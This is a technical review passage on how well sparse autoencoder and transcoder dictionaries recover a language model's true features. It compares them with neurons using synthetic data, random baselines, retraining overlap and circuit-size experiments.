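An absorbed or split latent still captures part of a concept that the model represents. A dictionary could also have readable latents and a low reconstruction error but divide the activations into units that the model doesn't use. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so researchers have tested dictionaries on artificial data, on models with random weights and on a small language model built to have known units. They have also repeated the same training to see whether the same latents reappear.

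### Artificial data with known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* generated activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a weighted sum of about 20 features. Each dictionary had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so its size and sparsity matched the data.

In one setting where every feature was equally likely to be active, a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

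In a more realistic setting, the most common features were active in about one example in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. At these frequencies, the most common 9% of features produce about 59% of all feature activity, so a dictionary can explain much of the variance without recovering the rest. Explained variance therefore could not show that TopK had recovered about five times as many features as the other designs.

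The features are hard to recover from these data. With 20 features active at once in 100 dimensions, interference typically reaches almost half of a feature's own strength, so a few dozen inactive features look as active as a typical active one. The correct solution was still learnable, since TopK found it when all features were equally common.

The features in this experiment were also active independently of one another, unlike those of a real model. The researchers reply that dictionaries that fail in a simplified case are unlikely to do better in a harder one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, likewise describe synthetic data as a lower bound, a test that any good design should pass. Their own artificial data include correlated features and hierarchies. *Sanity Checks* ran the same four designs on these data and measured recovery as the average cosine similarity between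 each true feature and its closest latent:

| Design | Variance explained, L0 of 20 | Recovery, L0 of 20 | Variance explained, L0 of 100 | Recovery, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

At an L0 of 20, the designs that explained more variance also recovered the features better, and at 100 the order was almost the same. Reconstruction was therefore useful for comparing these designs, even though a dictionary that explained 80% of the variance had a recovery of only 0.32. But it is not always a reliable guide, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matching Pursuit dictionaries, which have a more elaborate encoder, use noise from superposition to reconstruct better without learning the true features.

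The lower-bound argument also has a weakness. On real activations, TopK dictionaries showed no special advantage over versions with random parts, and the researchers concluded that TopK succeeded on their artificial data because the setup was simplified. If so, the simplified setup may also partly explain why the other designs failed.

### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also trained dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 latents. If the usual measures reflect learned features, a fully trained dictionary should clearly beat one in which an important part stays random. The researchers tried three such baselines:

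- **Frozen Decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** each direction can move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, and training adjusts only the latents' thresholds and directions.

For BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160, the results were:

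| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probe accuracy, one latent | Probe accuracy, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probes classify texts by properties such as language or topic, and guessing scores 0.5. The editing test replaces some of the latent activations on a word such as "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". It then checks whether the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French.

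The paper's best-known comparisons come from different baselines, and no single baseline came as close on every measure. The Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.79 against 0.85 on explained variance in its JumpReLU version, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing in its BatchTopK version. The explanation score also comes from the Soft-Frozen BatchTopK version, and is given as 0.88 against 0.90 in the body of the paper but 0.87 against 0.90 in the abstract. The Frozen Decoder scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probe accuracy.

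The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees and reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. The researchers calculate that such a dictionary has almost no chance of coming within 0.8 of an arbitrary feature, which makes a close match very unlikely but still allows a useful partial one. When they raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity to about 0.31, explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691. Probe accuracy fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, so those two measures depend little on how far the directions can move.

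Either frozen decoder can get a high explanation score because the score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and both baselines train the encoder freely. The Frozen Encoder is a more relevant test because training can't change what its latents respond to. About 30% of them scored above 0.7, so some readable latents appear even without that training, but far fewer than in an ordinary dictionary.

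The gap of 0.02 between the Soft-Frozen and trained dictionaries could also be partly noise, since it comes from one run with 200 latents per dictionary. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated SAEBench's explanation test five times on one Gemma dictionary and concluded that a difference between two single runs is unreliable if it is below 0.016.

Reconstruction does separate the fully trained dictionaries from the random baselines. An explained variance of 0.785 instead of 0.852 means 45% more error, and the trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across three layers of two models. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probes and 20 of 30 on editing. Training therefore helps a dictionary capture something about the activations, but a good explanation score is little indication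 of how much.

### Models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries as usual but randomised the model. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK dictionaries on the residual stream at several layers. They compared each trained model with its untrained initial state and with two versions whose trained weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these two versions kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a token had no consistent representation.

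A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described 100 latents from each dictionary and judged the descriptions by fuzzing. Scores for the trained and random versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose explanation scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

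The latents in trained and random models differed more than their scores did. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models this spread grew in later layers, but in random ones it stayed low, so most latents responded to one or a few tokens, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". Latents that responded to many different tokens tended to score poorly in the random models, but some in the trained model scored well.

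A random network can produce readable latents because the text already has structure, and the network passes it on. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of features, $x = Dz$, where $z$ holds their strengths and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A layer with a random weight matrix $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same features are active with the same strengths, but in new directions. Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network with a ReLU made even unstructured Gaussian inputs easier to reconstruct sparsely. They did not determine which effect matters more in the transformers.

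A latent that fires on "papers" in a random model can correctly describe the model's activations, because they do contain information about the word. The score doesn't show that training taught the model to use that information. The researchers conclude only that average explanation scores cannot establish that dictionaries found what a trained model has learned, not that dictionaries missed it. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers consider the result valid but partly due to the scoring procedure. That seems plausible, because latents for single words are the easiest to describe and test. It is also a criticism of the scores that most dictionary papers report.

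### Training the same dictionary again

If dictionaries find a model's own features, two dictionaries that differ only in their random starting weights should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two such dictionaries one to one. They counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared in dictionaries with about 131,000 latents for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% in dictionaries a quarter of that size for Pythia 160M. When they trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in the other eight.

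Two dictionaries can have a low overlap even if all their latents are correct. If Llama had about 437,000 equally useful features and each dictionary found a random 131,000 of them, two dictionaries would share only 30%. But the nine Pythia runs don't fit the assumption that all latents are equally likely to be found. If each latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each of the other eight runs, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. The actual figure is 35%, which suggests that some latents recur almost every time while others hardly ever do. Those that hardly ever recur could be rare features from a very large pool, or arbitrary ways of dividing up the same activations.

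Some latents without a match are easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The closest latent in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. Another unmatched latent, for definite articles and similar words in legal language, scored 0.91. Paulo and Belrose chose these examples for their high scores, and latents that recurred in more runs scored higher on average. Still, a latent that is easy to interpret may be absent from another dictionary trained on the same data.

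The degree of overlap depends heavily on the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries and in those with more active latents, and more overlap after longer training. Dictionaries trained with the older ReLU design and its sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), about 64% of latents in a TopK dictionary for Pythia-70M had a match in both of two other runs when 64 latents were active at a time. This share fell to 56% with 128 active and to 3% with 256. The last setting is extreme, because the activations have only 512 dimensions and most of the latents hardly ever fired. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Lim and colleagues compared only decoder directions and let several latents share one match.

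Some of the disagreement between runs may come from the training method rather than the model. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of it to the encoder and decoder being free to vary independently, and its modified training made both ReLU and TopK dictionaries agree more across runs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed defence of dictionaries on this point in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% in at most 5%. They then removed random groups of latents from a dictionary, taking four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, which more than made up for the unstable latents firing less often (on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%). Removing the unstable latents still did much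 less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions, so the latents that matter most for coverage are also the most likely to recur.

As a group, the unstable latents spanned nearly the same region of the activation space in every run, although their individual directions changed, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. A dictionary can therefore recover the right plane but represent it with arbitrary axes. It may cover that plane well, but a description of one of those axes is not a description of one of the model's own features.

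When the same researchers trained dictionaries on a randomly initialised GPT-2, many latents still had high detection scores but few recurred in other runs, so recurrence can also reveal something that explanation scores miss. Recurrence alone doesn't prove that a latent is a true feature, because all the runs share a training objective, and an error that the objective rewards, such as absorption, could recur in every one. The runs in these studies also used the same data in the same order, which probably makes their latents easier to match.

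### A language model with known units

*Sparse Transformer* offers a test on real text, using a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories. In each MLP layer, exactly eight of 8,192 neurons fire on a token, so the right decomposition of the layer's output is known. Small groups of these neurons, most of them readable, also account for the model's behaviour. For 14 of 15 prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to keep 95% of the probability that the full model gave to its next word, with a median of 12.

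The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder for the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. For each neuron's output direction, they found the most similar latent and averaged the cosine similarities:

| Dictionary | Normalised error | Average similarity to the true directions |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

The SAE reconstructed the output almost perfectly but mostly failed to recover the units that produced it. If the true directions were spread evenly, 8,192 random latents in this 256-dimensional space would give an average match of about 0.24. The averages for the SAE and the transcoder don't show how well individual neurons were matched. If every neuron were matched either perfectly or only at chance level, these averages would mean that about 30% of the neurons were matched perfectly for the SAE and 62% for the transcoder.

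This is stronger evidence than the artificial data provide, because the features came from training on language and the SAE had the right width and sparsity, so it could have learned the true directions. But several sets of eight directions can add up to almost the same output, and an SAE is trained on that output alone. A transcoder must also predict from the layer's input which latents should be active, and this rules out some of the wrong solutions.

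The transcoder still scored higher than the SAE when the researchers changed its sparsity rule so that it no longer matched the layer it imitates. With four active latents, the transcoder averaged 0.661 and the SAE 0.378. With BatchTopK, they averaged 0.701 and 0.411. The transcoder's advantage may still come from its similarity to the layer, since both compute a linear map and then select the largest values, so the advantage could be smaller for an ordinary MLP.

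Imitating a layer's computation doesn't guarantee finding its original units either. In a second experiment, an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons and no limit on how many could fire learned to reproduce the same layer with a normalised error of 0.078. Each of its neurons combined roughly 150 of the original ones. One mixed neurons for parts of the body, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns. The transcoder's sparsity must therefore have helped it come closer to the original units.

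The model is tiny, and its neurons mostly represent concrete things such as loud noises or a character's hunger. Its sparse layers also fit the assumptions behind dictionaries unusually well. An ordinary language model may not have a single correct list of units to recover.

### What a passing result is worth

*Sanity Checks* describes good scores as possibly necessary but not sufficient evidence of meaningful features. A necessary test can still be useful, mainly when a dictionary fails it. Suppose 95% of dictionaries with the right features pass a test, and so do 90% of those with the wrong ones. If the probability that a dictionary has the right features starts at 50%, a pass raises it to only 51%, while a failure lowers it to 33%.

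Comparisons with suitable baselines make a pass more informative. *Sanity Checks* recommends training all three frozen baselines on the same data as any new dictionary and reporting the gap on each measure separately. Heap and colleagues want routine comparisons with randomised models, along with measures of how abstract the latents are. Checking whether latents recur takes more compute, but Lim and colleagues found that they could predict recurrence from six statistics of a single run, such as how closely a latent's direction resembles its neighbours'. Their predictions had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 from firing frequency alone.

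Explanation scores are particularly hard to validate. As Chanin points out, artificial features have no meaning to put into words, so no one can use artificial data to test whether a higher score goes with better recovery of the features. A model like *Sparse Transformer*, which processes real text and has known units, would allow that test.

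## Were neurons scored on equal terms with dictionary latents?

An explanation score can't show that a latent is one of the model's own features. It might still show that latents are easier to describe than neurons, but only if both are tested the same way. The two 2023 papers behind this claim tested them in quite different ways, and the main comparison in one paper did not include neurons.

### Latents against coordinates of the residual stream

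Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual stream of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. Their main comparison used 150 units per method, and the dictionary had twice as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. They compared the latents with the stream's own coordinates, random directions, PCA components, and components from independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for directions where the distribution of activations is least like a bell curve. The latents' lead shrank in later layers. In layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the last layer they were hardly better than the alternatives.

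The residual stream's coordinates are not neurons, and Cunningham and colleagues found them no easier to interpret than random directions. Outscoring them is therefore little evidence that latents are more interpretable than neurons. In an appendix, they test MLP neurons against a dictionary with one latent per neuron. Many latents scored higher than the neurons, but they call the success mixed because so many latents were dead. Outside the early layers, even a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons could have fewer usable latents than there were neurons, because fewer than half were active enough to score.

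The researchers checked two ways in which the test might favour latents. First, latents still scored higher on random text alone, especially in early layers. Second, a latent fires only above a threshold, while a PCA direction is active about half the time, so the researchers limited PCA and ICA to as many directions per token as a dictionary uses. This difference in activity explained only a small part of the latents' lead. The researchers did not limit neurons in the same way.

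In the same paper, replacing the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with its dictionary reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, which shows how much the dictionary missed. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, so the loss rose by ln(40/25), or about 0.47, and the typical probability of the correct token fell from 4% to 2.5%. Dictionaries of different sizes had similar average interpretability scores, even those with fewer latents than the stream has dimensions, although the small ones reconstructed the activations less accurately.

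### Latents against the neurons of a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues compared latents with real neurons. They trained a 4,096-latent dictionary on the activations of the 512 ReLU neurons in a one-layer transformer. One of the researchers then rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. For each unit, he formed an interpretation and scored, out of 14, how well it fitted the active tokens and the tokens that the unit makes more likely. The examples came evenly from the whole range of activations. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, so he could not form any hypothesis for a typical neuron.

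Two automated tests supported his judgment. In the first, Claude wrote a description of each unit from about 49 examples and used it to predict activations on 60 others, each nine tokens long. Its predictions were better for latents than for neurons. In the second, Claude used the same description to judge which of 100 tokens the unit makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time on average for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. The second result is harder to dismiss as a by-product of training, because training an SAE on MLP activations uses no information about how they affect the output.

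When the researchers shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a dictionary on the result, its latents had a higher median score on the first automated test than those from the trained model. Many of the shuffled model's latents fired on a single token, which made their activations trivial to predict. The trained model's latents still scored higher in the human ratings and the output test, so those two are better evidence for the latents than the predicted activations are.

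The model recovered 79% of the loss when the dictionary's reconstruction replaced the MLP activations. Bricken and colleagues consider such percentages overestimates, and in informal experiments they reached similarly high figures by training a new transformer with a small MLP. A larger dictionary, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5%, but the human ratings are for the smaller one. Its latents had a higher median rating than the neurons (12 versus 0), but they left at least a fifth of the layer's contribution unexplained, while the neurons left none.

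### Neurons limited to the most active few

Paulo and colleagues compared latents and neurons in much larger models. To make the neurons sparser, they counted a neuron as active only if it was among the 32 or 256 most active on that token. They drew test examples from the whole range of activations and reported these median scores:

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
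| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 residual-stream latents | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 MLP latents | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Untrained dictionary with random directions | 0.55 | 0.54 |

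This is the strongest published evidence that latents are easier to describe. Llama's neurons scored no better than the untrained dictionary, and going from 256 neurons to 32 raised the scores by at most 0.03. The comparison within Llama's MLP layers is the most relevant, because the larger Gemma dictionary describes the residual stream, not the MLP layer that the neurons belong to. In Llama, the gap between latents and neurons is still 0.24 for fuzzing and 0.26 for detection. But the table doesn't show how much of the model either set of units covers, because it omits reconstruction errors, and keeping only 32 neurons also discards part of the layer's activity.

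### Choices that favour one side

Differences in how often units are active can bias a comparison toward either neurons or latents. On random text in the one-layer model, latents were inactive on an average of 88% of tokens and neurons on 54%. If a test mixes strong activations with random text, a sparse unit is easier to predict because it is nearly always either clearly on or off. Bricken and colleagues also weighted each example by how common its kind is in ordinary text. Many latents then scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less.

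Suppose, for example, that a latent fires on one token in 10,000, and its description picks out all of those tokens but also one in 1,000 of the others. That gives ten false alarms for every correct prediction, and a correlation of only about 0.30. For a unit that is active on 46% of tokens, the same rate of false alarms leaves the correlation above 0.99. Bricken and colleagues object that the weighted score rewards descriptions for identifying when a latent is silent instead of when it fires. The objection is reasonable, but it means that the size of the latents' lead depends on a choice about sampling.

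Most recent models also use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A latent's activation is never negative. If a neuron is positive on legal text and negative on recipes, a single description has to cover both, and the neuron looks polysemantic even though each sign has a clear meaning. Splitting the neuron into two units, one for each sign, would be fairer. Cunningham and colleagues instead set the negative values of the residual-stream coordinates to zero, which discards half of the activity. The one-layer model doesn't have this problem because its ReLU neurons never have negative activations.

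Testing only the strongest activations tends to favour neurons that respond to several things. Cunningham and colleagues took half of the test fragments for their main score from the strongest activations, whereas Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range, which may partly explain why their neurons scored so badly.

Some comparisons also use the wrong vector. The coordinates of an MLP layer's output are not neurons, because the output projection has already mixed the neurons together, and the coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons either. Arora and colleagues point out that recent work on circuits has not used the MLP's hidden activations, which are the neurons' values, as a baseline. They want every new dictionary method to include this baseline.

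The dictionary usually also has more units. In the one-layer model it had eight latents per neuron, so two features that share a neuron could each have their own latent. Dictionaries are meant to separate features this way, but a reader then has eight times as many descriptions to go through. The number of units is probably not the main reason for the higher scores, since Cunningham and colleagues found similar scores in dictionaries smaller than the space they describe.

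None of these comparisons lowers the dictionary's score for what it fails to reconstruct. In the invented example with the weighted average, giving the reconstruction error a score of zero was enough to put the neurons ahead.

### The same benchmark for both

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran neurons, SAEs and transcoders through SAEBench. The title refers to a way of reading an MLP layer as a memory, in which each neuron's input weights are a key that the input may match and its output direction is the value the layer then retrieves. Their SAEs were released dictionaries for MLP outputs. They also tested a version of each layer that keeps only the ten largest neuron activations on each token, and a model with random weights. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, they found:

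| Measure | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top 10 neurons | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |
| Explanation score | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Probe accuracy | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Editing: other attributes unchanged | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.943 | not given |
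| Editing: target attribute changed | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | not given |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

In the editing tests, every method left other facts about the same thing unchanged but almost never changed the intended fact. The last row measures whether units can separate two properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession.

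The SAE scored higher than the neurons on explanation and on separating correlated properties, and the same was true in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, the explanation score was 0.817 for the SAE and 0.751 for all neurons, and the separation score was 0.219 for the SAE and 0.048 for the neurons. Ye and colleagues warn that the separation scores are highly unstable. Probe accuracy in Llama was nearly equal, at 0.879 for the SAE and 0.876 for the neurons.

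Neurons did better on absorption and variance explained, but so did the random model, so neither is evidence of good units.

Ye and colleagues conclude that dictionaries offer only a minimal advantage, partly because the differences between methods are small compared with the spread of the results, which they give as about ±0.27 for explanation scores. This standard is too strict. In Gemma the SAE beat the random model by only 0.10, so by the same reasoning the benchmark could not distinguish a trained dictionary from a random network. If we instead measure from the random model, the margins in Gemma are 0.03 for neurons and 0.10 for the SAE, and in Llama they are 0.10 and 0.16.

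The neurons' score of 0.710 is also about what a judge would usually get on SAEBench by always answering "inactive". This comparison is rough because a dense neuron is probably active in some of the test's random passages too.

Keeping only the top ten neurons narrowed the gap in explanation scores to 0.01 in both models. But those neurons explained just 16% of the variance in Gemma and 24% in Llama, compared with 70% and 59% for the SAEs. In both models, their probe accuracy was slightly lower than the random model's. The neurons therefore matched the SAE's coverage or its explanation score, but no version matched both. This may be partly due to how the researchers selected neurons. They kept only ten, while dictionaries usually have an L0 of at least 20, and they kept the largest values, which excludes the strongly negative activations that both models can have.

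### What a human reader found

Ye and colleagues also had one of the researchers classify 50 units of each kind from Gemma 2 2B. The researcher saw the ten texts that activated each unit most strongly, in random order, and was not told the unit's origin.

| Units | Surface pattern | Concept | Not interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top 10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE latents | 6 | 9 | 35 |
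| Transcoder latents | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The SAE latents and the neurons scored almost the same, whereas the medians in the one-layer model were 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. Some of this difference could come from showing only the strongest activations, which tends to make neurons seem more interpretable. But that doesn't explain why 70% of the SAE latents were uninterpretable, since a latent should be easiest to interpret from its strongest activations.

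With 50 units of each kind, the result is also imprecise. The SAE's share of interpretable units was 2 percentage points higher than the neurons', but the data are compatible with an advantage of up to about 20 points. The transcoder did better than both, with 27 interpretable units to the neurons' 14. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although most of it comes from units that respond to surface patterns, such as a particular word or punctuation mark.

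In a second task, the annotator guessed where each unit came from and was right for 86% of the ordinary neurons but for no more than 28% of any other kind of unit. The neurons were recognisable by their activations, which were typically small and highly variable. Raters may therefore recognise neurons even when a unit's origin is hidden, and this could also have affected the ratings by Bricken and colleagues.

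The methods scored similarly but often found different units. Ye and colleagues matched each transcoder latent to the neuron with the closest output direction. The best match had a cosine similarity below 0.3 for 66% of latents and above 0.9 for only 3%. They could not determine whether the unmatched latents split neurons into simpler parts or describe something the layer doesn't compute. The share of latents that match a neuron may depend on the layer and on which latents are active, since Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that latents closely aligned with single neurons make up a substantial fraction of those active in late layers.

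### How large a gap has to be

The choice of test text can shift an average score by more than some of these gaps. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same Pythia-160M dictionary on four collections of text in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. The average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 and the average detection score from 0.655 to 0.688. When a neuron score and a latent score come from different papers, the choice of text alone could therefore explain a difference of up to about 0.14 on simulation or 0.03 on detection.

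Smaller gaps can count within one paper, because the units share a pipeline. Chanin's repeated runs of SAEBench suggest that a gap between two single runs should be at least about 0.016 to count. The SAE's lead of 0.01 over the top ten neurons is below that, but its leads of about 0.07 over all neurons are well above it. The gaps of 0.11 to 0.30 that Paulo and colleagues found between latents and neurons are larger still. Both thresholds are rough guides, because they come from tests of dictionaries, and neurons may be noisier. They also apply only to averages. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples from the same text, the ten highest-scoring latents on most of their measures overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict.

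A high score can also come from how a test is built. In fuzzing data from Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents, inactive snippets tend to have more marked tokens than active ones. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) showed that a rule that only counts the marks, and is given the number in inactive snippets, reaches an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the descriptions. Removing this cue changed the gap between two Gemma 2 9B dictionaries by only 0.004, compared with a published gap of 0.03, so the cue matters more for interpreting a single score than for comparing those dictionaries.

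Chen examined fuzzing data only for latents. The cue could be stronger or weaker for neurons, because the number of marks depends on how many tokens activate the unit. But the cue cannot explain Paulo and colleagues' detection results, because a detection test marks no tokens, and the latents led by as much on detection as on fuzzing.

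## Do neurons or dictionary latents account for more behaviour at equal sparsity?

Explanation scores compare neurons and latents by how well we can describe them. We can also compare them by how few of each we need to reproduce something the model does. In an early comparison, latents did much better, but it compared them with units that were not MLP neurons in the sense used here. Using MLP neurons and a better way of choosing them has closed the gap on one grammatical task. On general text, neurons do better on some measures and latents on others.

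### An early lead for latents

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, searched Pythia-70M for the units behind subject–verb agreement. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", some with a phrase between the subject and the verb. To see how much a unit matters, we can replace its activation on one sentence with its activation on the other and measure how the model's preference for one verb form changes. Doing this for every unit would take too long, so they estimated the effect from gradients. If $m$ is the preference and $\Delta a$ is the difference between the unit's two activations, the estimate is

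$$\Delta a \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a=a_i}$$

where the $a_i$ are evenly spaced values between the two activations and $N$ is 10. This is the method of integrated gradients. The researchers kept the units with the largest estimated effects and fixed the others at their averages.

Circuits of fewer than 100 dictionary nodes accounted for most of the preference, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Ablating a few dictionary nodes removed the preference, but with neurons this took hundreds. Machine learning researchers also rated the latents in one agreement circuit as more interpretable than the neurons, at 62 out of 100 compared with 30.

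The difference in circuit size overstates the advantage of dictionary latents, because the dictionary circuits could also include reconstruction errors. Each error node is a vector of 512 numbers in this model, but it counts as one node, just like a latent. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes cannot be fairly compared with neurons. When they removed the residual stream's error nodes, the model's performance fell sharply, and adding more latents could not fully restore it. Performance fell less when they removed the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs.

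The neurons were also a weak baseline. Marks and colleagues call any coordinate of an activation vector a neuron, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. Their 1,500 neurons were coordinates of the vectors their dictionaries describe (attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream), not of the MLP's hidden activations.

Small circuits can also leave out most of a behaviour. The researchers labelled every latent in a circuit for sentences with a relative clause, such as "The athlete that the managers like". The circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so the part they could explain restored only about a fifth of the preference.

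### The same task with MLP neurons

Arora and colleagues (ICML 2026) repeated the agreement test on the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. They chose units using 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types and tested the circuits on 40 others. Circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of its outputs, at similar faithfulness and completeness.

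The choice of coordinates can matter this much because one neuron's effect can be spread over many output coordinates. Suppose a single neuron produces the whole preference, and the direction it adds to the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates that contribute equally. Keeping 90% of the effect would take one neuron or about 3,700 output coordinates. Real effects are not this concentrated, but Arora and colleagues found that estimated effects varied more among neurons than among the other kinds of coordinate, with more extreme values, so a few neurons can account for more of the total.

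The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the latent circuits. Replacing integrated gradients with a method called RelP closed the remaining gap. RelP treats the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and part of each MLP's nonlinearity as constants, so it can estimate every unit's effect in one pass back through the network. Integrated gradients took ten passes and can be noisy in deep networks.

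RelP also corrects for double counting in gated MLPs, where a neuron's activation is a product. With the nonlinear factor $s$ held constant, the activation is $h = s\,g\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are both weighted sums of the input $x$. Multiplying the gradient by the input then gives

$$x \cdot \frac{\partial h}{\partial x} = s\,(g\,u + u\,g) = 2h$$

Each MLP on a path would therefore double the estimate, so five MLPs would multiply it by 32. RelP halves the gradient at each product to prevent this. The researchers used the approximations only to choose the units, and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

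With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This is a tiny part of the network, since Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons and the study counts each one separately at every token. RelP improved the circuits for MLP-output SAEs only slightly and did not improve those for residual-stream SAEs. Neurons also did well when the researchers chose units without paired sentences. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neuron circuits were competitive with latent circuits, and the width of the SAE made little difference.

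As in the earlier study, the SAE circuits could include error nodes, each of which contains 4,096 numbers in Llama. A circuit of 199 latents and one error node therefore counts as the same size as a circuit of 200 neurons. This rule favours the SAEs, so matching them is a stronger result for the neurons than it appears from the curves. However, the comparison did not include transcoders.

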